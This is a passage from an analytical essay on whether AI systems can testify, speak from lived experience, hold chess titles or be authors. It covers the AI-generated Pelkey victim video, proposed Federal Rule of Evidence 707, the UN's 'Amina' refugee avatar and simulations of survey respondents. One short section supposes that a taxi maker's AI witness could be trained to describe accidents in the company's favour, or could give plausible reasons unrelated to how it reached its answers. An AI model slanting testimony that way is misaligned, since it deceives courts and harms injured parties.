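A witness also personally promises to tell the truth and can go to prison for breaking that promise. No AI system can make that promise in an American court today, however accurate its account might be. Giving evidence therefore looks like a human-origin task, though much of it consists of ordinary noticing, remembering and describing.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

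In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, during a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, and at his sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video of an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey speaking. In the script, quoted in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the likeness introduces itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", tells Horcasitas that they probably could have been friends in another life, and says it believes in forgiveness.

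AI supplied the face and voice, and Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge.

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available in the case. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The total sentence was less severe than this comparison suggests, because Lang let the manslaughter term run concurrently with a term of more than two years for endangerment. Prosecutors had wanted consecutive terms, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

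It is hard to tell how the video affected the sentence. A victim's forgiveness is normally a reason for leniency, but Lang imposed the maximum even though he remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. The video may have made Pelkey more likeable and the killing seem worse, or Lang might have chosen ten and a half years anyway.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected at the hearing, so the appeal could succeed only if the error was fundamental. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they matched a statement Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read out in court.

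The three judges disagreed. They compared the video with photographs in an earlier Arizona case, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they recorded a real event. The video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as the victim's own. The figure said at the start that it was made with AI, but the judges held that no disclaimer could cure the error. They had no objection to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*).

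Lang will resentence Horcasitas, but as of October 2026 the hearing had no date. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script aloud herself, which she said would change the delivery method but not Chris's sentiment.

None of this was strictly testimony. A victim impact statement tells the court how a crime has affected people, and comes after the verdict. Under Arizona law, victims who speak at sentencing do so "not as a witness". They take no oath, and the defence can't cross-examine them. Witnesses at a trial face stricter rules.

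### What the rules require of a witness

Suppose a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist while a pedestrian and an empty self-driving taxi are waiting at the junction. The pedestrian can testify if they meet three conditions in the Federal Rules of Evidence. These rules govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have copied them.

Rule 602 requires personal knowledge, so the pedestrian must have seen the light and can't repeat what a friend told them. Expert witnesses are exempt because their job is to give opinions on facts that others have established. Rule 603 requires an oath or affirmation to tell the truth, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". The other side can also cross-examine the witness. In criminal cases the Constitution guarantees this by giving defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

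A witness needs very little intelligence to meet these conditions. In *Wheeler v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court allowed a boy of about five and a half to testify at the trial of the man accused of murdering the boy's father. The boy had told the judge that he knew the difference between the truth and a lie, and that if he lied they would put him in jail.

The taxi can't be a witness, because Rule 601 lets "every person" testify and the taxi isn't a person. Its recording can still be evidence. A court will normally want some proof that the recording is what it appears to be, and an engineer from the taxi company could give it. Nobody has to cross-examine the recording, because the hearsay rule, which keeps out most second-hand statements, applies only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for example, a federal appeals court accepted a satellite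 image on which Google Earth had automatically marked a set of coordinates. The judges reasoned that the program had placed the marker, so there was no human statement to exclude.

This sometimes makes a machine's output easier to admit at trial than a person's statement. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use one forensic expert to pass on the statements of an absent analyst who tested the drugs. The analyst has to testify and face questions. This requirement doesn't apply to a printout from the testing machine, although the machine can also be wrong.

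### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has spent three years on this problem. When an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But a party could try to avoid that test by offering the output through someone who merely "pressed the button", such as a clerk who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The committee fears that errors would stay hidden in the program, since "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

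Its proposed Rule 707 would close the gap. When a party offers AI output without an expert, and the output is of a kind that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, the party would have to show that:

- it will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
- the system applied them reliably to the case.

The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Some commenters thought it was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. Another worry was that the rule would encourage the use of AI output without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

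In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output, and makes the party warn the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low rate of error. If nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that it hasn't been shown to be reliable, but good enough test results could outweigh the lack of an explanation.

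The committee did not submit the new draft for approval or another round of comments. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper by an association of companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October 2026 to hear from technical experts on whether the rule is needed. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

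Draft Rule 707, if it passes, would treat an AI system more like a laboratory instrument than a witness. Nobody would ask the system to swear an oath or face the defendant, and the weight given to its output would depend on its record of accuracy.

### Testimony as a sign of the truth

Some philosophers think of human witnesses in much the same way. David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe what people tell us because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. On this evidential view, the word of a witness who is usually right is good evidence of what happened, just as the reading on a thermometer that is usually right is good evidence of the temperature.

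The strength of such evidence can be written as a formula. Let $r$ be the probability that a witness says "the light was red" if it was red, and $f$ the probability that they say so if it wasn't. After hearing the report, a juror should update the odds like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{red} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{not red} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{not red})}.$$

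If the pedestrian is right 90 percent of the time either way, then $r/f = 0.9/0.1 = 9$, and a juror who began at even odds should be 90 percent sure. If the taxi's system is right 99.9 percent of the time, the ratio is 999. Three independent pedestrians who agreed would give $9^3 = 729$, so it would take four to outweigh the taxi's system. People who stood at the same corner and talked about the crash afterwards aren't independent. A friend of the driver's who would say "red" whatever the colour has $r = f$, so the ratio is 1 and the testimony is worthless.

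Machines have plenty of room to do better than people here. In *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (2020), Gary Wells and colleagues pooled studies of real police line-ups. More than a third of the witnesses who picked someone picked a stand-in whom the police knew to be innocent, which is far from ceiling performance. This isn't a general error rate for witnesses, because recognising a stranger's face is harder than seeing the colour of a traffic light.

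A machine's testimony may be less impartial than a thermometer's reading, though. If the taxi itself had hit the cyclist, its maker would have a lot to lose, and might have trained the system, perhaps unintentionally, to describe accidents in ways that favour the company. That would bring $r$ and $f$ closer together, just as friendship does for a human witness. On the evidential view, this is a reason to test the system carefully, which is roughly what Rule 707 would require. A system that passed would, on that view, be the better witness.

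The view also makes sense of the Arizona ruling. Wales's beliefs about her brother are some evidence of what he would have said. Having a lifelike figure speak them doesn't make them stronger evidence, but it may well lead a judge to treat them as stronger.

### Testimony as giving one's word

Richard Moran, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks the evidential view leaves out what is special about telling someone something. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) builds on an example by Paul Grice. If you show a man a photograph of his wife kissing somebody else, the photograph is evidence whatever your motives are, and he would have learned as much by finding it on the floor. A drawing of the same scene gives him a reason to believe it happened only if he thinks you are telling him that it did.

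Speech, like a drawing, is a strange kind of evidence because its maker could have produced anything. People normally treat being told something directly as a better reason to believe it than overhearing it by accident. If words were only a sign, like a footprint, the opposite should be true, because learning that someone produced them deliberately to make us believe something should make us more suspicious.

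According to Moran's assurance view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to rely on that. If the statement is false, you have a complaint against the speaker. You can't have a complaint against a thermometer that gives a wrong reading, though you may have one against the shop that sold it. The oath fits this view well, since it makes the speaker's responsibility explicit and would be pointless for an instrument.

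Jennifer Lackey objects in *Learning from Words* (2008) that a speaker's taking responsibility doesn't by itself give anyone a good reason to believe. An honest witness can take full responsibility for a statement and still be wrong most of the time. An eavesdropper, to whom the speaker has promised nothing, may learn just as much as the person being addressed. The objection seems right about belief. Moran can reply that listeners use a speaker's reliability to judge whether to accept an assurance, but the assurance is still what the speaker offers. Courts look for both reliability and assurance, so they let lawyers challenge a witness's eyesight and memory and also make the witness swear an oath.

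On this view, the trouble with the Pelkey video was that nobody took responsibility for its central claim. Wales presented the words as Pelkey's, and he could not answer for them. If she had read the script herself, she would have been the one claiming that her brother would have felt this way, and the lawyers could have pointed out that she was guessing.

The best case that an AI could give its word starts from companies. A company has no feelings or conscience of its own, yet it gives guarantees and pays when they turn out to be false. In American civil cases, lawyers can even question a company under oath, through a person it chooses to speak for it. That person has to report what the company knows but needn't have seen any of it. On Moran's account, a speaker must be able to put something forward as true, give reasons for it, and be held to it later. An AI can already do the first two,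 at least outwardly. It might manage the third if it had a lasting identity, a public record of its past statements and money set aside for damages.

Fear of punishment can't be essential to giving one's word. A dying witness who will never face a perjury trial can still promise to tell the truth, and can still betray the people who believe them. This answers a sceptic who says the company example depends on the person testifying, because a prosecutor could charge that person with perjury, whereas a court can't jail an AI and a fine would fall on its owner.

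It is a more serious problem that nobody can say which thing would be making the promise. The company may run thousands of copies of the same model, retrain it next month and then delete it. If the system lied about the red light, the cyclist might blame the copy in that taxi, the model or the developer. Blaming the developer seems most natural, but then the developer gave the assurance and the AI was only its instrument. Moran also requires the speaker to take on responsibility freely, and it is doubtful that a system trained to sound confident has done so. (People, too, learn to keep their word partly through praise and blame, so training can't settle the matter by itself.)

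These objections are strong against today's systems, but meeting them doesn't require a human speaker. A legislature could require a testifying AI to keep a fixed identity and answer for its record. That might make the AI more acceptable to a court that wants an accountable speaker, but greater accountability wouldn't make a machine's poem more acceptable to someone who values a poem because a human wrote it.

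### The parts of testimony

A threshold definition compares people and machines at cognitive tasks, so it matters which parts of the pedestrian's testimony are cognitive performances at all.

Having been at the junction is a fact about where someone was, not an ability, and no amount of ability can make up for its absence. It doesn't separate people from machines either, because the taxi was also there, with cameras pointing in every direction. Even if the taxi experienced nothing, it is hard to see what difference that makes to evidence about the colour of a traffic light. Experience would matter if the question were how much the crash hurt, but only the cyclist could answer that from experience, and the pedestrian would be no better placed than the taxi.

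Noticing and remembering what happened are cognitive tasks on which people and machines are easy to compare. Human memory is fragile. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none. The students might have remembered a real crash better or worse than a film. Still, a lawyer's question can't change a video file in this way.

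The evidence committee has also drafted a rule, 901(c), for suspected deepfakes. A party who alleges that AI fabricated a recording would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the problem.

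Reporting accurately is also a performance. A witness has to put what they remember into words, answer the question the lawyer asked, and admit what they don't know. Testers could stage incidents, as with jurors, and question people and machines about them a month later. The pedestrian and the taxi can take this test on equal terms, and a machine could win it by a wide margin.

Answering for what one says is partly a skill. Testers could score how well a witness under cross-examination gives reasons, corrects mistakes and avoids overstating their certainty. The committee's remark that AI can't be cross-examined is truer of a face-matching program than of a system that can talk. In some ways lawyers could question such a system more thoroughly than a person, for example by rewording a question a thousand times, or by changing the colour of the light in the recording to see whether the answer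 changed. The system might still give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, but people do that too.

The rest of answering for a statement depends on the witness's standing, as jury service depends on the juror's. The five-year-old in *Wheeler* had standing that a far more accurate machine would lack, because the court could hold him to his promise in a way that it can't hold a machine. If a system notices, remembers and reports better than any human witness, its immunity from perjury charges is a poor argument that it isn't superintelligent, even though its developer could truthfully tell a regulator that it can't testify.

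## Speaking from lived experience

An aid worker who asks a refugee about food in the camp listens because the refugee has queued for rations and gone hungry when they ran out. In 2025, researchers at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research tried out an AI that answers such questions in a refugee's place.

Amina is an animated avatar that talks like a woman living in Metche, a camp in Chad for people who have fled the war in Sudan. In the conversation that opens 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, Amina describes escaping the city of Al Junaynah in June 2023 and trying to keep "my kids" safe. None of this happened to any particular woman. *Does the United Nations need agents* (Albrecht, 2025) explains that a program gathered dozens of surveys and reports about refugees, along with folklore, news and social media posts. Amina looks up relevant passages, and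 a language model turns them into an answer.

The main purpose was to let aid workers ask about people's needs when an ordinary survey would be too slow or too dangerous. Quick answers could also help them make a case to distant donors. (A second avatar, Abdalla, plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, so that negotiators can practise on it.)

The researchers tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys of real refugees. None of these surveys was among its documents. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer in the survey, and Amina got 16 right. It said it had been to school, although 77 percent of the women surveyed had not, and that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, although 54 percent of households said theirs hadn't. It also gave no clear answer about its own anaemia or measles vaccination. The marking was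 generous in at least one case. When asked which of four dangers it had faced on the journey, Amina named three and got the mark because they included the most common one.

Matching the most common answer is also a strange standard for someone describing their own life. Fifteen of the questions were about the respondent or their household. Based on the percentages Albrecht gives, a real refugee picked at random would match the most common answers to these about 71 percent of the time. Amina matched 11 of the 15, or 73 percent, which is about the same. But a real woman who had been to school would be right to say so even if that was not the most common answer, while Amina has no life to check the same answer against.

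*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that aid workers and mediators at a May 2025 workshop objected to the whole idea of avatars speaking for refugees. One commented that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Others feared that the avatars would play down real suffering or confirm aid workers' biases. Albrecht did not propose Amina as a ready solution, and wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to have the power to approve or change such a system.

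The case for Amina is strongest where nobody can interview the residents, such as in a war zone or a town with an Ebola outbreak. Even there, its information could be badly out of date, because no document would yet record that the well failed yesterday. Albrecht also points out that ordinary surveys are unreliable, since interpreters often have no training and people may shade their answers if they think aid depends on what they say. This argument is weaker, because Amina's documents include surveys of the same kind, so its answers presumably have the same faults.

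### Simulating a thousand people

Social scientists have similarly tried to replace the people they study with language models. In a method often called silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to a model (a 45-year-old Black woman in Ohio who votes Democratic, say) and asks it to fill in a survey as that person. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that models could reproduce the political attitudes of American demographic groups quite well this way. If the method worked generally, researchers could survey thousands of simulated people in minutes for very little money.

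Imitating a group is easier than imitating one of its members. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could imitate individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours on their life, work, family and politics. The participants then took a personality test, played games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer the same questions that person had answered.

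Two weeks later the participants did everything except the interview again. People often don't repeat their own answers, and it seems unfair to expect a simulation to predict what the person can't reproduce. So the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency. If $a$ is the share of the person's first answers that the simulation matches, and $r$ is the share that the person repeats two weeks later, the score is

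$$N = \frac{a}{r}.$$

Suppose Maria answers 150 questions and gives the same answer to 120 of them when asked again, so $r = 0.80$. Her simulation matches 108 of her first answers, so $a = 0.72$ and $N = 0.72/0.80 = 0.90$. Her neighbour repeats only 100 answers, and his simulation matches 90 of his first answers. He also gets $N = 0.90$, though his simulation was wrong on 18 more questions than hers.

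This score makes the person the ceiling. Maria scores exactly 1 by definition, and a simulation that scored 1 would match her own consistency. The score doesn't indicate what it would mean for a simulation to be better than Maria at being herself.

The 2024 version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported an average score of 0.85. In late 2026 the team revised the work, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and removing 27 questions that nearly repeated ones from the interview. The table gives the new results. Its last column rates each simulation on a scale where 0 percent matches always guessing the most common answer and 100 percent matches the person's own consistency.

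| What the simulation has to go on | Answers matched | Divided by the person's consistency | Progress from guessing to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | about 0.75 | 0% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

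A score of 0.92 makes the best simulation look closer to Maria than it is, because someone who knew nothing about her could score about 0.75. The simulation covers two thirds of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score. The revised version puts the plain match rate first, which is less flattering and easier to interpret.

Some of the simulations' success comes from looking up answers in the interviews. Each two-hour interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave good grounds for inferring the answers to about another three in ten. However, removing a random 80 percent of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

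The interviews didn't help with the money games, in which players decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The simulations predicted individual choices no better than guessing the average for each game. They were too biased towards the choice that earns the most money. No one said in their interview how they would play, and what people say about their values may be a poor guide to what they do with money.

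Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

### Predicting Maria better than Maria

A person's consistency is not a strict ceiling. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each time Maria hears it she gives her usual answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Her two answers agree with probability

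$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

With $p = 0.9$ that is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. A simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her first answer 90 percent of the time, for a score of $0.90/0.82 \approx 1.10$. It gains because its answers don't vary randomly, which is also why a system giving the common opinion beat the extra labeller on rude comments. Park and colleagues found scores slightly above 1 on some questions in their first analysis. For example, the simulations matched 97 percent of people's answers about whether their mother had worked while they were growing up, while people matched themselves only about 92 percent of the time.

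The Claude simulations were also more consistent than the people they imitated. When run twice, they gave the same answer about 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the people.

So a machine might one day predict what Maria will say better than she could, but saying what she thinks is a different task. If she changes her mind about the death penalty between the two surveys and her simulation matches her first answer, the simulation scores better than she does on that question. That doesn't mean it knows her opinion better than she does. Maria can be mistaken about facts, such as her mother's job, but she is usually the authority on what she now believes about the death penalty, and a prediction of that belief is correct only if it agrees with her.

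Polling has the same ambiguity. According to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion. One reason is accuracy, since AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Pew accepts that AI may get better at imitating real answers, but still holds that the point of polling is to ask real people about their views.

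Whether that is right depends on what the poll is for. A shampoo company that wants to know which bottle will sell needs only a good forecast, and should use the most accurate source. A government that asks citizens about a new motorway is partly giving them a say, and a correct forecast of their answers wouldn't do that, just as a correct forecast of a jury's verdict isn't a verdict. The objection to Amina at the workshop was mostly about people having a say, and better accuracy would not answer it.

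### Stereotypes and averages

Other researchers have had less success with simulated individuals, which they often call digital twins. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and the people they copied, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no information about the person. The conflict with the match rates above is smaller than it looks, because a simulation can match many people's answers just by giving the most common ones, and that does not raise the correlation.

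Twins can also get the average right while predicting almost nothing about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes a framing experiment, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes what people pick. The twins closely reproduced the overall effect, but each twin's response was almost unrelated to that of the person it modeled. In the experiment where the twins tracked individuals best, the overall effect came out in the wrong direction.

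AI "digital twins" of survey respondents are most accurate on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared twins with real polls for a survey company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The twins came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, where a new survey would be most useful.

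In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) explain why some of these errors are likely. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They first argue that models misportray groups. Text is rarely labelled with its author's identity, so what a model learns about blind people, for example, comes largely from sighted people writing about them. A model asked to speak as a blind person may produce what a sighted person imagines a blind person would say.

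They also found that models flatten groups, giving less varied answers than the group's real members do. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which pulls its answers towards those of the typical member. Even a prompt that works can encourage the idea that identity determines opinion, as though being a woman or 70 explained what someone thinks about taxes.

Giving simulations more information about a person reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. In the revised work by Park and colleagues, simulations based on age, gender, race and politics agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time, but with the actual person only 61 percent. With the person's interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 percent. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70 to 87 percent of the real spread. Simulated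 people's attitudes were still too predictable from their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 among even the best simulations.

People also have trouble imitating groups they don't belong to, though more with some groups than others. In experiments published in 2006, the sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues had judges question two hidden people, one of whom was pretending. Colour-blind people could pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it. Collins's explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while few people have spent much time among those with perfect pitch. If so, people can learn to talk convincingly about an experience they haven't had by hearing enough from those who have. Language models have been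 trained on a great deal of writing about romantic heartbreak, but probably on rather little by women in Metche.

### The same comforting words

In these experiments, the AI's answers differ from the person's. Matan Rubin and colleagues removed that difference in nine experiments with 6,282 participants, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and got a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written their reply and others that an AI had.

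People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and models. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that a supposedly human reply had involved AI found it less supportive. When given a choice, many people preferred to wait days or even weeks for a human's reply rather than get an AI's reply at once.

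The waiting is better evidence than the ratings that $b$, the extra worth of having a person do the work, is large here, because someone who is upset has a good reason to want an answer today. This doesn't show that people would wait that long in a real crisis.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated $b$ from quality by varying both who wrote a reply and who people thought had written it. Replies by an AI made people feel more heard than replies by humans did, but labeling a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard. In the notation used for the jury member clause, $q_M > q_H$, and $b$ favors the human. An exception clause requiring testers to ignore $b$ would let the AI win at comforting people.

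Rubin's team also varied the kind of empathy the replies expressed. The label mattered more when a reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them than when it emphasised understanding the situation. Participants seem to have accepted that a machine could understand why losing a job hurts, but not that it felt for them. This resembles the label effects on art, where people also wanted something from the maker that they couldn't find in the work.

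The humans in these experiments were anonymous strangers. Participants were waiting for anyone who could feel and care, and many presumably assumed that only humans can. But the widow wants a condolence letter from one particular person, her husband's friend.

### What lessons can't teach

The philosopher Frank Jackson devised a thought experiment about whether someone can know everything about an experience without having had it. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and the brain. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded in 1982 that there are facts no physical description can contain, though he later gave up this view.

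David Lewis agreed that Mary's lessons couldn't have taught her what seeing red is like. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he says that no description will convey the taste of Vegemite to someone who has never tried it either. But he thought that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact, much as someone does when learning to ride a bicycle. Once she has seen red, she can remember seeing it, imagine it and recognise it when she sees it again.

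In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul applied the idea to major decisions. Having a child, for instance, teaches people what being a parent is like and also changes what they care about. Paul argues that people without children can't rationally make the choice by imagining how parenthood would feel, because they lack the experience they would need to imagine it. Parents can't give them that experience by describing their own lives, even at length. Paul accepts that people can sometimes decide without such knowledge. For example, they can know that being eaten by a shark would be bad without having experienced it.

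An aid worker who has never gone hungry can often decide how much grain to send without knowing what hunger is like. They need to know how many people are short of food and by how much. Someone who has lived on rations may notice things an outsider would miss, perhaps that families sell grain to buy firewood, but they can tell the aid worker.

If Mary learns a fact when she first sees red, an AI that has never felt anything is missing facts about hunger, grief and pain, however much it reads. If Lewis is right that she gains only an ability, the AI could have all the facts and still be unable to imagine being hungry. Its answers might be worse as a result, which researchers can test, but Collins's results with colour-blind participants suggest that the difference may be hard to detect in conversation.

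Lewis also thought that experience is only the usual way of getting these abilities. In principle, precise enough brain surgery could give Mary them without showing her anything red. No surgeon can come close to doing this, but engineers can already copy and edit the inner workings of an AI. If one system ever knew what hunger was like, they might be able to give that knowledge to another that had never been hungry.

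### Information, experience and one person's life

People who say that Amina can't speak as a refugee may mean that it lacks information, that it lacks experience, or that it hasn't lived the life it describes. All three are true of Amina, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in how long they will stay true.

A lack of information is the easiest problem to fix. Amina was missing the fact that most women in the camp had never been to school, which one more survey would have supplied. The interviews supplied this kind of missing information for the simulated Americans. Information that nobody has written down or will tell a machine is harder to get, but a foreign aid worker has that problem too. An AI that had talked with every household could easily have more information about the whole camp than any one refugee.

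Whether machines will always lack experience depends on whether they can be conscious. Philosophers disagree about that, and Amina's answers give no evidence either way. If machines can't be conscious, none will ever feel for a person who has lost their job, as many of Rubin's participants seem to have wanted. If they can, a future system might know hunger or grief, or something close to it. It might also have experiences that no human could, and people would then have to rely on descriptions of them. Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence leave consciousness open, so under them a lack of experience matters only if it makes the machine perform worse.

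No advance in AI would give a machine the life of a particular woman who fled Al Junaynah in 2023. Even a system that felt hunger as she did would not be the person who walked to Chad. When she says "I was afraid for my children", she is reporting what happened to her. Any other speaker who says it is either quoting her or saying something false.

No other human can speak from her life either, including her sister and the world's best novelist. So if "describe your own journey to Chad, as the person who made it" counts as a cognitive task, there is a task like it for every person alive, and only that person can win it. It seems more sensible to say that being her isn't an ability, just as the pedestrian's having stood at the junction isn't one.

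A perfect copy of her brain running on a computer is the hardest case. It would remember the road and the fear as vividly as she does, and might believe that it had walked there. Philosophers who think a person can survive such copying could say that the copy is her, so she is still describing her own life. Those who think she can't would say that the copy has accurate memories of a journey somebody else made. On both views, only she can speak from lived experience of her journey.

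## Chess titles and copyright: roles that rules reserve for people

Some roles are closed to machines only because an institution has a rule about who may hold them. No change in the law could make Amina a woman who walked to Chad, but a computer program could probably become world chess champion within a few years if the International Chess Federation (FIDE) let programs enter.

### The best chess and the world title

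Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked chess player, is rated 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, rates Stockfish 19, a recent version of the leading program, at 3905. CCRL (2026), a testing group, rated an older version at 3792 in May.

On the Elo scale, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

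points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. With Pohl's figure, $D$ is 1,101 and Carlsen should score about 0.18 percent, or one draw every 280 games and no wins. With CCRL's figure, $D$ is 988 and he should get a draw about every 150 games.

These estimates are rough because human and computer ratings are on different scales. Pohl fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 and measured other programs against it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to warn readers not to compare it with human ratings. Programs and top players hardly ever meet in rated games, so the real gap could be much larger or smaller than 1,000 points. Whatever the exact gap, programs already clearly outperform all humans at chess, so it isn't a human-ceiling task, even though it is unsolved.

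The world chess champion is whoever wins a match between two eligible people, and need not be the best player in the world, human or otherwise. FIDE has run the championship since 1948. Gukesh Dommaraju of India holds the title and has been defending it in Geneva since 24 November 2026 against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Neither is the top-rated player. Carlsen chose not to defend the title in 2023, so it passed to someone else while he stayed first in the rankings.

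People still care about this match. The prize fund is $2.5 million, and the players earn $200,000 for each game they win, according to UZA's *Sindorov va Gukesh o‘rtasidagi jahon chempionligi bahsining mukofot jamg‘armasi ma’lum* (2026). In 2025 the Esports World Cup in Riyadh added a chess event with a $1.5 million prize fund, and Chess.com announced that it had passed 200 million members, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Broadcasts usually show a program's assessment of the position beside the board, so spectators often know better than the champion which move is best. They keep watching anyway, presumably for the reason Susskind gives, that people enjoy seeing other people push their limits.

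### Catching players who use a computer

The title would lose its meaning if the champion secretly played Stockfish's moves. FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid players to use notes, advice or other sources of information during a game. A player who has an unapproved phone in the playing area normally loses the game, and arbiters can search bags and clothing. In 2019 a photograph showed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE banned him for six years and withdrew his title.

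The rules let players prepare with chess programs, and every leading player does. Sindarov could memorise a surprising move from Stockfish before a game and then play it. If a friend in the audience signalled the same move to him during the game, he would be cheating. The move would be equally strong either way, but the rules require him to find or remember it himself once the game has started.

Officials also look for cheats statistically, by comparing a player's moves with a program's. Suppose players of a certain strength choose the program's favourite move 55 percent of the time, and one of them chooses it on 170 moves out of 250. The expected number is 137.5, with a standard deviation of

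$$\sqrt{250 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 7.9,$$

so the player is about 4.1 standard deviations above it. If the moves are independent, an honest player would do this roughly once in 50,000 attempts. That sounds conclusive, but hundreds of thousands of people play rated chess, and a few honest ones will have a result like this sooner or later. It is a good reason to search someone's pockets, but not proof.

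This kind of detection works only because people play noticeably worse than programs. A careful child and a program both play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nobody could tell from the child's moves whether a program had supplied them.

### Stephen Thaler's picture

Copyright law reserves the role of author for people. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system that he calls the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to the US Copyright Office to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself only as the owner. He wrote on the form that the machine had created the picture "autonomously". The office refused because no human had made it.

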